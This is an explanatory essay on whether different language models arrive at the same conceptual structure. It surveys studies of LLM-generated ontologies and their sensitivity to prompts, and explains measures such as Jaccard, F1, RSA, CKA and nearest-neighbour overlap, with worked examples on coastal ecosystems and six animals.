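# Do different language models arrive at the same conceptual structure?

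## What does it mean to say that a language model has an ontology?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible continuation is. It can write whole answers by repeatedly picking a likely continuation and adding it to the text. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. An ontology is an account of what kinds of things there are and how those kinds relate. For example, it might include mangroves as a kind of tree and trees as a kind of living thing. The word comes from philosophy, and computer scientists adopted it for the structured lists of concepts they write for databases and other software.

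When people ask several language models to judge the same case, it matters whether the models sort things into the same categories. But "the model's ontology" can mean several things, and two models can match in one sense and differ in another.

### How a model turns text into vectors

Developers begin with a program whose internal numbers, often billions of them, are random. They run text through it and compare its prediction at each point with the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Then they adjust the numbers slightly to make that token more probable, and repeat this with more text. They don't have to give the program a list of categories. The 23 openly available models that Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* were trained on between 300 billion tokens (the Pythia models) and 18 trillion (Qwen2.5).

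A trained language model processes its input in layers, 24 of them in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 64 in the largest that Hu and colleagues used. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called a vector. The next layer computes a new vector for the token from its current vector and those of the tokens before it, so "bank" after "river" gets a different vector from "bank" after "savings". The vector that a model computes for an input at a given layer is its *representation* of that input at that layer. One can picture it as a point in a space with many dimensions (2,048 in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google).

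The individual numbers in a vector mean little, and two models may use different numbers of them. The distances between vectors are more informative. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so vectors are well suited to representing degrees of similarity. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* gives the example of a system that has processed many sentences about horses and then encounters a donkey for the first time. If the two vectors are close together, much of what the system learned about horses carries over to donkeys.

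It is less obvious that distances should also track a relation as strict as "is a kind of". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation. They start from WordNet, a lexical database that links nouns to more general nouns, and find that words near each other in this network turn up together more often in text: "tree" with "plant" more often than "tree" with "organism". For two words *i* and *j* the quantity that matters is roughly

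log( P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) · P(*j*)) ),

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding both words in the same short window of text, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) are the frequencies of each word alone. The value is zero if the words meet exactly as often as chance predicts. Word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, in effect compresses the table of these values. Nava and Wyart prove, for an idealised tree in which every branch forks in two, that if the quantity is positive and shrinks with distance in the tree, then the vectors must spread out in a fixed order. The main direction of variation reflects only how general a word is. The next one splits the tree at its root, animals from plants, and later ones make finer cuts, such as birds from fish. Real word2vec vectors show this pattern, and so do the vectors with which Gemma 2B scores candidate next words, far more clearly than when the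 researchers shuffled the labels.

So the distances do reflect a taxonomy, at least approximately. Nava and Wyart argue that because word counts alone produce this pattern, it is not evidence that a model has special machinery for hierarchies. Their result also gives a mundane reason to expect models trained on similar text to resemble each other. *Avoiding Conflict* addresses an older worry that a vector for "cat" may capture only the concept of a word, since it summarises occurrences of the word and not encounters with cats. It replies that word vectors are not full models of anyone's concepts, but are good enough approximations for studying the structure of a conceptual space.

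### Reality, conception, document

Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, try to describe the most general categories (object, event, property and so on) in ChatGPT 3.5's answers. They distinguish three senses of "ontology". It can mean what exists, that is, the kinds of entities in some part of reality and their relations, as in the ontology of chemistry. It can mean how a person or group conceives of a domain, such as Galen's conception of human anatomy, which differed widely from reality. It can also mean a document, such as version 228 of ChEBI, a database of chemical entities. Such a document usually records somebody's conception and is meant to be true of reality.

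Köhler and Neuhaus argue that, strictly speaking, a language model has none of the three. It has no access to reality beyond its training documents. It may have processed ontology files in training, but it processed them like any other text and keeps no copy of them. To argue that it has no conceptualization either, they use the well-known comparison of language models to parrots that produce text at random and without comprehension. Someone can teach a parrot to say that there are possible worlds, but nobody would conclude that the parrot believes it. They therefore call it a "category mistake" to credit a language model with a conceptualization.

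Köhler and Neuhaus consider whether a model might have absorbed the combined views of the millions of people who wrote its training text, just as the parrot's phrases reflect its trainer's views. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) defends a similar position, that a language model models the many internal world models that people have put into words. Köhler and Neuhaus reject the idea because the model's answers are inconsistent. ChatGPT classed a shadow as a concrete entity in one conversation and declined to do so in another. Within a single session, it described national flags as having both physical and abstract characteristics, then called a national flag physical and not abstract.

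The argument that a parrot understands nothing depends on what having a concept requires, so experiments on category systems can do little to settle it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the argument works only on an externalist view of meaning, where words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and from the things they refer to. On a rival view, a concept is defined by its role in inference, which leaves it at least open whether a language model has concepts. The charge of incoherence, by contrast, is empirical, and it concerns one model that is now several generations old. Köhler and Neuhaus also qualify it themselves, since they found a "stable core" of categories that recurred across many conversations, and most answers stayed the same under rephrasing.

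To study that core without attributing concepts to anything, they introduce a fourth sense of "ontology". A text is *ontologically committed* to a kind of thing if it logically entails that such things exist, and an ontology of the text is a theory that systematises these commitments. When they asked ChatGPT directly for its most general categories, it listed categories from the philosophical literature, which they observed were not necessarily the ones underlying its other answers. So they asked indirect questions, such as what the difference is between a monkey and a hammer.

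### The case from the inside

Köhler and Neuhaus looked only at text, but other researchers have found a good deal of order in the vectors inside the models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) lists earlier findings of geometric structure for colours, geographic location, time and concept hierarchies. The location and time results include work by Gurnee and Tegmark on Meta's Llama-2 models.

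Order in the vectors could still be idle, though. Machine-learning engineers call almost any intermediate state a representation, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a stricter test. An internal state represents some feature if it meets four conditions together:

- the state carries information about the feature, so that knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other;
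- the system can exploit this information;
- exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes of circumstance;
- the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto counts as a representation in this sense if someone navigates by it, but not if they can only use it to mop up milk. Yetman concludes that such representations drive some of what language models do, and that memorisation and table look-up cannot explain all of it. He leaves open whether these representations are concepts. Most experiments that compare models use the engineers' looser sense, in which a vector counts as a representation whether or not anyone has shown that the model uses it.

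Hu and colleagues placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that stressed the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, its emotional associations, or general knowledge about it. Context shifted every word's vector, each in its own direction and by its own amount, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15 per cent of the variation. Yet under a given prompt, the pattern of relations among the words was similar across models. This weakens the inference that models have no underlying structure because their answers change with the prompt. It does not refute Köhler and Neuhaus, since a model with orderly vectors may still contradict itself about shadows. The experiment shows that different models respond similarly to the same prompt, but it does not show that any one model keeps its structure under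 every prompt.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that richer internal representations bring a system no closer to meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) cautions against inferring that a model's internal states are *about* some part of the world because they match it. They may be right, but we can compare models without resolving these questions. The comparison requires only a less demanding notion, *conceptual structure*, which is the way a model relates concepts to one another, whether or not it writes these relations down.

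### The same facts in a different order

Suppose two language models sort the same six animals. The first sorts by habitat, putting the dolphin, penguin and sea turtle in one group and the camel, ostrich and tortoise in another. The second sorts by ancestry, pairing the dolphin with the camel, the penguin with the ostrich, and the sea turtle with the tortoise. Neither grouping is mistaken, and both models answer every factual question alike, including that the dolphin is a mammal and lives in the sea. But no two animals grouped together by the first model are grouped together by the second.

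Something similar happens among people. In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues studied 32 expert fishermen in Wisconsin, 16 of them Menominee (a Native American people) and 16 from the neighbouring European-American majority. The two groups fish in much the same ways for much the same species. Each man sorted cards naming up to 44 kinds of fish into groups that "go together by nature" and then explained his groups. The majority-culture experts gave taxonomic or anatomical reasons 62 per cent of the time and ecological reasons, such as living in rivers, 6 per cent of the time. The Menominee experts gave taxonomic or anatomical reasons 33 per cent of the time and ecological reasons 40 per cent of the time. But the two groups agreed closely about which fish eats which (a correlation of 0.93). After further experiments, the researchers concluded that the groups had the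 same knowledge but differed in how they organised it and what came readily to mind.

The groups partly agreed in how they sorted. A single shared pattern accounted for 57 per cent of the variance across all 32 men, and the Menominee also had an ecological pattern. We should expect partial overlap between models too, and expect its size to depend on how the request is worded. A model asked which things "go together by nature" has to choose a sorting principle, which it doesn't have to do if asked which things "live in the same water".

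### Where two models can agree

Researchers have compared models at several levels, and the six animals show how these differ.

| Level | What one compares | With the six animals |
|---|---|---|
| Written ontology | explicit lists of concepts and their relations | Do both models file the penguin under "bird", or does one file it under "sea animal"? |
| Distances between concepts | which vectors lie near which | Is the penguin's vector nearer to the ostrich's or to the dolphin's? |
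| Individual features | single components of the vectors that often match a concept | Do both models have a component that is active for sea animals in general? |
| Answers | replies to the same questions | Do both reply that penguins cannot fly? |
| Errors | the questions that each gets wrong | Do both call the dolphin a fish? |

Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly may miss the same ten questions or entirely different ones. The written ontology, at the top of the table, depends partly on how it is extracted. Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, built concept hierarchies by repeatedly asking GPT-3.5 for subcategories. The is-a relation in a hierarchy has to be transitive, meaning that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of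 C. GPT-3.5's answers broke this rule by classifying hospitals as healthcare facilities and healthcare facilities as commercial buildings, but hospitals as not commercial buildings. Funk and colleagues imposed transitivity, so their hierarchy is partly a product of their algorithm, which would make a second model's hierarchy transitive too.

### Agreement, convergence and "the same data"

*Agreement* is how similar two models are at one moment, by a stated measure. *Convergence* is an increase in agreement as models become larger, better or longer trained. Two models whose similarity score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale that ends at 1 are converging, though they still have little in common, while two that stay at 0.7 agree without converging. Hu and colleagues report evidence of both. When they compared how their models relate concepts, most pairs scored above 0.7 across most layers, which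 is agreement. They also compared how context shifts each word's vector in the strongest model and in the others. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were more similar to the strongest model. This suggests convergence, but the researchers compared finished models and did not follow any model as it improved.

"The same data" is ambiguous too. It can mean the same training data. Pythia models of every size were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and the six that Hu and colleagues used range from 0.4 to 12 billion parameters. Such control is rare. More often, companies' training data overlaps because they all draw on the public web, but outsiders cannot determine how much. Some models are also derived from others. Mistral AI made its three Ministral 3 models by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller versions to imitate it.

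It can also mean giving two trained models the same material in a prompt, such as an article about coastlines, and asking each for an ontology of it. Each model processes the article with parameters from its own training. If the two ontologies match, the cause may be the article or what both models had already learned about coasts.

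## Do different models write the same ontology when given the same material?

One can compare two models' concepts of coastlines by asking each to write an ontology, but the results depend heavily on how the models are asked. Researchers usually ask a model many small questions and use a program to assemble the answers. With the same starting phrase and the same questions, only the model varies, so differences between the ontologies come from the models or from chance. Funk and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5 hierarchy had the problem with hospitals, published one such program, and other researchers have since run it on a second model.

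### Growing a hierarchy from one phrase

The user supplies a *seed concept*, such as "Animals". The program then applies the following steps to every concept in the hierarchy, starting with the seed.

1. *Existence.* The program asks the model whether the concept has any "generally accepted subcategories". If the answer is no, it moves on to the next concept.
2. *Listing.* It requests the most important subcategories 100 times, but cuts each answer off after the first token. It keeps every first token that turns up at least a set number of times, between 5 and 20. This number is the *frequency threshold*. For each surviving token it then requests one complete list that starts with that token, and it merges the lists.
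3. *Description.* The model writes a short definition of each candidate. The program includes these definitions in its later questions.
4. *Verification.* Four questions follow. Is the candidate a kind of thing or a single instance? Is it a kind or a part? Does it fall under the seed concept? Does it fall under the concept that led to it? If the model answers no to either of the last two, it may propose a better name. If the new name fails as well, the program drops the candidate.
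5. *Insertion.* A concept can have several parents, so the program has to find every place where the candidate belongs. It starts from the most general concepts and works down, skipping everything beneath a concept that the candidate does not fall under. Then it works up from the most specific concepts to find the candidate's children. If two concepts each fall under the other, it asks whether people use the two names interchangeably.

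The program stops when it has explored every concept or reached a chosen *exploration depth*. With a depth of 3, it looks for subconcepts only of concepts fewer than three links from the seed.

The checks are there because early versions produced bad results. One chain led from trees to apples to iPads, and another run produced "Customer-driven Scalability-focused Profit-driven Action-oriented Closing Keynote Speeches". Even with better prompts, verification rejected 624 candidates for the seed "Buildings" and kept 402 concepts, while for "Goats" it kept 24.

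The same model wrote three different ontologies of goats when the program's threshold changed. At a threshold of 20, the program found nothing below "Show Goats". At 10 it found "Nigerian Dwarf Show Goats", and at 5 it also found "Coat color/pattern", which is not a kind of goat. The model also mixed two ways of sorting goats, by use (dairy, meat, fibre) and by breed (Saanen, Boer). Funk and colleagues think that the right order depends on what the ontology is for, and that a person has to decide it. Two models could therefore differ about goats without either being wrong, like the two that sorted six animals by habitat and by ancestry.

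Two runs of the same model can also differ by chance. If a model begins its list with a certain token 10 per cent of the time, and the threshold is 10 out of 100, the binomial formula gives the token about a 55 per cent chance of passing. Two runs will therefore disagree about it roughly half the time. When the token fails, the program can still pick up the concept from a list that starts with another token. Otherwise it loses the concept, and possibly everything it would have found underneath.

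### Two models on the same coast

In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models*, Soares and Wassermann (2026) ran the program on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The runs date from 2024, so the models are several generations old. They wanted an ontology of the "Blue Amazon", Brazil's maritime territory, but when they used "Blue Amazon" as the seed, GPT-3.5 produced no subconcept that passed the checks. After some trial runs, they chose the seed "Coastal ecosystems", a depth of 3 and a threshold of 10.

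They then changed the seed's capitalization, added or left out Brazil, wrote the seed in English or Portuguese, and in some runs added an instruction to answer in Portuguese. They also ran the plain English seed twice on each model, a few minutes apart, to see how much a model's output varies when the wording stays the same. The table gives the number of concepts in each ontology, including the seed.

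| Seed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal ecosystems, first run | 18 | 62 |
| Coastal ecosystems, second run | 20 | 94 |
| coastal ecosystems | 5 | 86 |
| Brazilian Coastal ecosystems | 1 | 51 |
| Brazilian coastal ecosystems | 2 | 19 |
| Ecossistemas costeiros | 24 | 99 |
| ecossistemas costeiros | 36 | 77 |
| Ecossistemas costeiros brasileiros | 12 | 51 |
| ecossistemas costeiros brasileiros | 33 | 33 |
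| The four Portuguese seeds, with Portuguese answers required | 10 to 26 | 1 to 11 |

On the repeated seed, ontologies from different models differ more than ontologies from the same model. GPT-4's second ontology is about one and a half times as large as its first, and both are at least three times as large as either of GPT-3.5's. From this row alone, one would conclude that the choice of model matters most.

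In Soares and Wassermann's tests, a change of wording could alter the size of one model's ontology by more than a change of model did. When they wrote the seed without its capital letter, GPT-3.5's ontology shrank to 5 concepts. GPT-4's had 86, which is between its two earlier results, so the capital made no visible difference there. When the models were told to answer in Portuguese, GPT-3.5 wrote the larger ontology. Across all 13 runs, GPT-4 averaged 45 concepts and GPT-3.5 averaged 18, but GPT-4's ontologies ranged from 1 concept to 99 and GPT-3.5's from 1 to 36.

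Soares and Wassermann could not explain why GPT-4 collapsed. They repeated those runs, some on other days, and got the same outcome. The program's design shows how a collapse can happen. A run ends if the model answers "no" to the existence question about the seed, or if every candidate fails verification. A result of 1 concept is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 lacked concepts for Brazil's coast. It wrote 33 and 51 concepts from the same two seeds when it was free to mix in English. Funk and colleagues had also developed their prompts on GPT-3.5, and wondered whether they would suit even the next version of GPT. Some of the difference between the models may come from how well the prompts suited each one.

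GPT-4 also varied between runs in how often it placed a concept under several parents. Its first run produced 62 concepts, which would have 61 links if every concept except the seed had exactly one parent. That run had 72 links, or 11 extra. The second run had 40 extra links, and the lower-case run had 60 extra although it contained fewer concepts than the second.

Five academics with backgrounds in ocean research graded the 20 ontologies that had at least 10 concepts from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on what an elementary-school pupil should learn about the topic. The average overall grades were nearly the same, 2.85 for GPT-3.5 and 2.82 for GPT-4, but the experts found opposite faults. They considered GPT-3.5's ontologies somewhat too small and graded their coverage 2.46, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4. They found the size and depth of GPT-4's ontologies mostly "quite exaggerated" and criticized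 repetition, such as singular and plural forms of one term as separate concepts. The graded ontologies averaged 22 concepts for GPT-3.5 and 58 for GPT-4. None of them satisfied the experts without revision.

Only two experts graded each of GPT-4's ontologies, and no expert graded the runs that collapsed. Still, the grades show that two models can get the same mark for quite different work.

### Newer models and published ontologies

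Later studies cover many more models, but most of them measure how close each model comes to an ontology that people have already written, rather than to the other models' ontologies. *CQ4OE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. It gave every model the same *competency questions*, which are questions that should be answerable from the finished ontology. From "Which plants eat animals?" a model should extract the classes "plant" and "animal" and the relation "eats". A complete ontology also needs a class of carnivorous plants, which the question doesn't mention. The study used six published ontologies as references, on wine, African wildlife, digital rights, water, video games and software, and cut each down to what the questions require.

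Each model's score was its F1, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of the model's terms that match the reference) and *recall* (the share of the reference's terms that the model found). On terms that the questions mention explicitly, the nine models scored between 59.1 and 66.5 per cent. Scores varied much more between subjects, from 48.0 per cent for wine to 90.5 per cent for wildlife. No model was best on every subject, and five of the nine came first on at least one.

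When the models wrote whole ontologies, they did worst on hierarchy. Average F1 was 59.7 per cent for class names, 31.8 for relation names and 16.7 for "is a kind of" links, including those that follow from other links. In the water ontology, a water meter is a kind of meter, a meter is a kind of sensor, and a sensor is a kind of device. The models tended to skip such chains and attach each item directly to something very general, such as "asset". For video games and software, they produced on average fewer than one hierarchical link, where the references contain 12 and 8, so their hierarchies resemble each other only in what they omit.

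In this study, then, the subject made more difference than the model. *OntoLearner* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, based on tests of twelve models, that failures depend on the ontology and not on the model. Its best evidence is a comparison of the Gene Ontology, a huge hierarchy of biological processes and functions, with a smaller ontology of materials science. Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted 159 links and wrongly rejected 4 on the Gene Ontology, but wrongly accepted 6 and wrongly rejected 34 on the materials ontology. Mistral Small, from a different company, made almost the same number of each error, with 155 and 4 on the first ontology and 3 and 36 on the second. Eight of the twelve models switched in this way from accepting too many links to rejecting too many.

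The other four did not. Qwen3-0.6B accepted too much on both ontologies, and Gemma-3-1B rejected too much on both. The benchmark's other results show even larger gaps between models. Two Qwen3 models scored 5.0 and 82.3 per cent at sorting geographical terms into types. For these benchmark results, the researchers had one search program pick the candidates for all twelve models, and each model only had to accept or reject them. That should make the models look more alike than if each had proposed its own. The claim that the model doesn't matter seems to me too strong for these numbers.

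In *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025) took the choice of names out of the task by giving twelve models the classes and relations of nine published ontologies. The models only had to work out how these fit together, for example which class is a subclass of which. Subclass links were the easiest, with an average F1 of 0.36. The figure was 0.64 for an ontology of people and their connections and 0.22 for one of music. Across all five kinds of statement tested, model averages ran from 0.065 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.197 (o1) and ontology averages from 0.055 to 0.221, so the model mattered nearly as much as the subject. The results probably differ from those of Li and colleagues because Bakker and colleagues mixed small models with large ones, whereas Li and colleagues' nine models were close in overall quality.

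### What equal scores leave open

It is tempting to read similar scores as agreement: if nine models all score about 60 per cent against one reference, surely they have written much the same thing. But this does not follow. Suppose that a reference has 100 links and that two models each recover 60 of them. They must share at least 20, since 60 and 60 make 120 and there are only 100 links to go round. They may share all 60. If the models hit or missed links independently of each other, one would expect 36 in common. In general, two models that recover *a* and *b* of *N* links share at least

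max(0, *a* + *b* − *N*)

of them. For scores as low as those for hierarchy, this minimum is zero. Two models that each recover 17 of 100 links might have found the same 17 or have none in common.

A score against the reference also counts every link that the reference lacks as an error, even though the models may agree on those links. If two models each wrote 100 links, 60 of them correct, they could share anywhere from 20 to 100 links. The same problem applies to repeated runs of a single model. Bakker and colleagues ran their whole experiment three times and got average F1 scores of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.130. The averages are stable, but we can't tell from them whether the models gave the same links each time.

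To find out whether two models agree, we have to compare their ontologies with each other. Here are two invented hierarchies of coastal ecosystems, one with 6 links and one with 8.

| Link | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| mangrove forest is a coastal ecosystem | yes | yes |
| estuary is a coastal ecosystem | yes | yes |
| salt marsh is a coastal ecosystem | yes | yes |
| coral reef is a coastal ecosystem | yes | yes |
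| seagrass meadow is a coastal ecosystem | yes | no |
| fringing reef is a coral reef | yes | no |
| seagrass bed is a coastal ecosystem | no | yes |
| sandy beach is a coastal ecosystem | no | yes |
| barrier reef is a coral reef | no | yes |
| atoll is a coral reef | no | yes |

The *Jaccard index* (*J*) divides the number of shared links by the number of distinct links in the two hierarchies combined, which gives 4/10 = 0.40. F1 is 2 × 4 / (6 + 8) = 0.57, whichever model is used as the reference. Each measure can be calculated from the other, because F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*). An F1 of 0.57 therefore doesn't mean closer agreement than a Jaccard index of 0.40.

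Both calculations treat "seagrass meadow" and "seagrass bed" as different things. If we count them as one, the models share 5 of 9 links, which raises the Jaccard index to 0.56 and F1 to 0.71.

Li and colleagues faced this problem when they compared models' output with the references, where one side may write "hasPart" and the other "containsComponent". Identical names match at once. For all others, they compute four similarity scores, three from spelling and one from vectors that reflect meaning, and average the highest three. Two classes can match if the average reaches 0.6, and two relations if it reaches 0.7. The program then pairs names from the best match down, using each name only once. For relations that the questions mention, F1 was 30.0 per cent when only identical names counted and 63.3 per cent when similarity of meaning alone decided, so comparing two models by exact spelling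 could easily underestimate their agreement by half.

Lenient matching has the opposite fault, because it can treat different concepts as the same. In Funk and colleagues' work, GPT-3.5 listed both "chocolate porters" and "chocolaty porters" as kinds of drink. It defined the first as beers brewed with chocolate or cocoa, and the second as beers that only have an aroma like chocolate. Comparing vectors can lead to the same mistake. Babaei Giglou and colleagues found a similarity of 0.91 between "biological process" and "regulation of biological process", which are separate entries in the Gene Ontology. Comparing definitions as well as names would help, at least with the porters.

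Extra levels cause another kind of mismatch. Suppose one model places mangrove forests and salt marshes directly under "coastal ecosystem", and another places both under "wetland" and wetlands under "coastal ecosystem". The first hierarchy has 2 links, the second has 3, and they share none, so the Jaccard index is 0. But the second hierarchy implies both links in the first. When we add the implied links, the second has 5 links, including both from the first, and the index is 0.40. Li and colleagues add implied links when they score hierarchies. Bakker and colleagues do not, and mention that their strict scoring rejects "a pizza is a thing" even where it follows from "a pizza is a food" and "a food is a thing".

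The sizes of the Blue Amazon ontologies alone limit how high their Jaccard index can be. Two lists of 20 and 62 concepts have at most 20 in common, so their index cannot exceed 20/62, or 0.32. For the seed "Coastal ecosystems", that is the highest value possible between any of GPT-3.5's runs and any of GPT-4's. The ceiling is 0.66 for GPT-4's two runs and 0.90 for GPT-3.5's. By this measure, the two models did not write the same ontology. But GPT-4's lists may have included all of GPT-3.5's concepts, in which case the models agreed on the basics and GPT-4 listed more. The share of the smaller list that appears in the larger would show whether this happened.

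Soares and Wassermann noticed that even GPT-3.5's two similar-sized ontologies differed in structure, but they report only sizes and grades, not how many concepts the ontologies share. The most useful comparison is therefore missing, between how much two models' ontologies overlap and how much two runs of the same model overlap. If two GPT-4 runs share only half their links, then a half overlap between GPT-4 and another model is no sign that the two represent coasts differently. Li and colleagues have made the 162 ontologies from their experiments public, and their matching program, which aligns ontologies with a reference, could also align one model's ontology with another's. The references are public too, so two models may agree on the wine ontology because both processed it in training.

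### The same categories, different boundaries

So far the models have started from a phrase, a set of questions or a list of names, but they can also start from a collection of examples. Software engineers who study bugs collect hundreds of reports and work out a taxonomy of causes by hand. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had five language models build new taxonomies from the material behind eight such handmade ones.

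The models built taxonomies using two methods. In TnT-LLM, a model summarises every item, then drafts and revises a set of categories. In CLIMB, a program first groups the items by the similarity of their vectors, and a model then names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. Depending on the model, the taxonomies covered 87.4 to 89.8 per cent of the human categories with TnT-LLM and 77.0 to 85.4 per cent with CLIMB. On this measure, the worst model with TnT-LLM did better than the best with CLIMB.

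The narrow range for TnT-LLM is some evidence that the models recovered similar categories. At nearly 90 per cent coverage, any two models must share most of the human categories. If each covers 87 out of 100, they share at least 74. But the measure accepts approximate matches between names and ignores any categories that a model adds. Nakashima and colleagues found that TnT-LLM tends to produce overly complex taxonomies, so the models may differ in many of the categories they add.

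They then tested whether different models apply the same categories in the same way, which comparing category names would not show. They gave a panel of language models a finished taxonomy and the original items, and each model independently assigned every item to a category. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's α, was between 0.57 and 0.65 for taxonomies made with TnT-LLM and between 0.49 and 0.59 for those made with CLIMB, depending on which model had written the taxonomy. Krippendorff's α is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would make two models differ on 80 per cent of items, an α of 0.6 means that they differ on 32 per cent. Agreement tended to be lower in the deeper layers of a taxonomy, where the distinctions are finer.

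Models can therefore draw category boundaries differently even when they are given the same list of categories. Some of the disagreement comes from the taxonomies. Agreement was higher for those whose categories overlapped less, although the correlation was modest (0.31), and labellers are likely to split on an item that fits two categories equally well. People also disagree when labelling; Nakashima and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers labelled 50 items and found 12 inconsistencies. Still, comparing written ontologies by their category names can miss this kind of disagreement between models. If two models both write "configuration error" under "build failure", a Jaccard index counts that as a shared link, even though the models may not put the same failures in that category.

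## How can the internal representations of two models be compared?

Written ontologies depend on prompts, thresholds and the matching of names. Researchers can avoid these dependencies by running the same words through two models and recording the vectors each one computes. This produces two tables of numbers with one row per word, and the researchers must then decide what counts as agreement between the tables.

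### Why the numbers don't line up

Comparing two models' vectors for "ostrich" number by number doesn't work, because each model's training starts from different random numbers. A distinction that one model encodes at position 7 of its vectors may be at position 2,000 in another's, or spread over hundreds of positions. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as a lack of natural correspondence between the hidden units of different networks. Many models also differ in *width*, which is how many numbers each vector contains.

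Even a single trained model could use different numbers and behave exactly as before. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, consider a layer that produces vectors, which the next layer multiplies by a table of weights. If someone doubled one entry in every vector and halved the weights that multiply it, the output would stay the same. Any reversible mixing of the entries would also leave the output unchanged, as long as the weights were adjusted to undo it.

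Suppose that one model represents the ostrich as (6, 1) and the tortoise as (8, 1), and another represents them as (−1, 6) and (−1, 8). Every coordinate is different, but the second pair is the first after a quarter turn, and the two animals are 2 apart in both models. This suggests measuring how similar every pair of items is within each model, and then comparing the two sets of similarities, an approach Kornblith and colleagues took from neuroscience. For *n* words, this gives two *n* × *n* tables, even if the models have different widths.

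### Three measures

Let *X* and *Y* be the two models' tables of vectors for the same *n* items.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) starts from the distance between every two items, *D*<sub>X</sub>(*i*, *j*) in one model and *D*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*, *j*) in the other. It ranks the pairs from closest to farthest in each model and correlates the ranks:

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = Spearman correlation of *D*<sub>X</sub>(*i*, *j*) and *D*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*, *j*) over all pairs *i* < *j*.

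*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. One first subtracts the model's average vector from each of its vectors. Then *K*(*i*, *j*) is the dot product of items *i* and *j* in one model, *L*(*i*, *j*) is the same in the other, and

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) · *L*(*i*, *j*) / √( Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² · Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)² ),

where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*, including *i* = *j*. If one reads each table as a single long vector, this is the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from 0 to 1.

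*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* (mKNN) depends only on which items lie closest to each other. If *N*<sub>X</sub>(*i*) is the set of the *k* items nearest to *i* in one model and *N*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*) the set in the other, then

mKNN(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*N*<sub>X</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) relies on this measure to argue that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

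The measures differ in which changes to one model's vectors leave the score unchanged. The table's entries for RSA and mKNN apply when those measures use straight-line distances.

| Change to one model's vectors | RSA | Linear CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| reorder the entries, or rotate the whole space | same | same | same |
| multiply every vector by one number | same | same | same |
| add one fixed vector to all of them | same | same | same |
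| distort all distances but keep their order | same | can change | same |
| rearrange items but keep everyone's *k* nearest neighbours | can change | can change | same |
| stretch the space in one direction | can change | can change | can change |

Many RSA studies measure the distance between two vectors as one minus the correlation between their entries. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) warn in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that RSA scores based on this distance can change when the space rotates.

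The last row concerns stretching, which the next layer's weights could undo. Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis ignore it. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that when each vector has at least as many numbers as there are items, any measure that ignores every reversible linear change normally gives all models the same score. With 1,024 words and vectors of 4,096 numbers, such a measure could not tell a trained model from a random one. They also argue that the stretch of a space carries information, because image networks trained from different random starts had similar main directions of variation. In their tests, CKA matched the corresponding layers of such networks, while the older measures failed.

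CKA gives most weight to the directions in which a model's vectors vary most. Two models could therefore differ in many directions with little variation and still score close to 1.

### Six animals by hand

Here are invented vectors for the six animals from the beginning, which one model sorted by habitat and another by ancestry. The first number represents ancestry (0 for mammals, 6 for birds, 8 for turtles and tortoises). The second separates sea animals from land animals and is ten times as large in the habitat model as in the ancestry model.

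| Animal | Habitat model | Its two nearest | Ancestry model | Its two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin | (0, 0) | penguin, sea turtle | (0, 0) | camel, penguin | penguin |
| penguin | (6, 0) | sea turtle, dolphin | (6, 0) | ostrich, sea turtle | sea turtle |
| sea turtle | (8, 0) | penguin, dolphin | (8, 0) | tortoise, penguin | penguin |
| camel | (0, 10) | ostrich, tortoise | (0, 1) | dolphin, ostrich | ostrich |
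| ostrich | (6, 10) | tortoise, camel | (6, 1) | penguin, tortoise | tortoise |
| tortoise | (8, 10) | ostrich, camel | (8, 1) | sea turtle, ostrich | ostrich |

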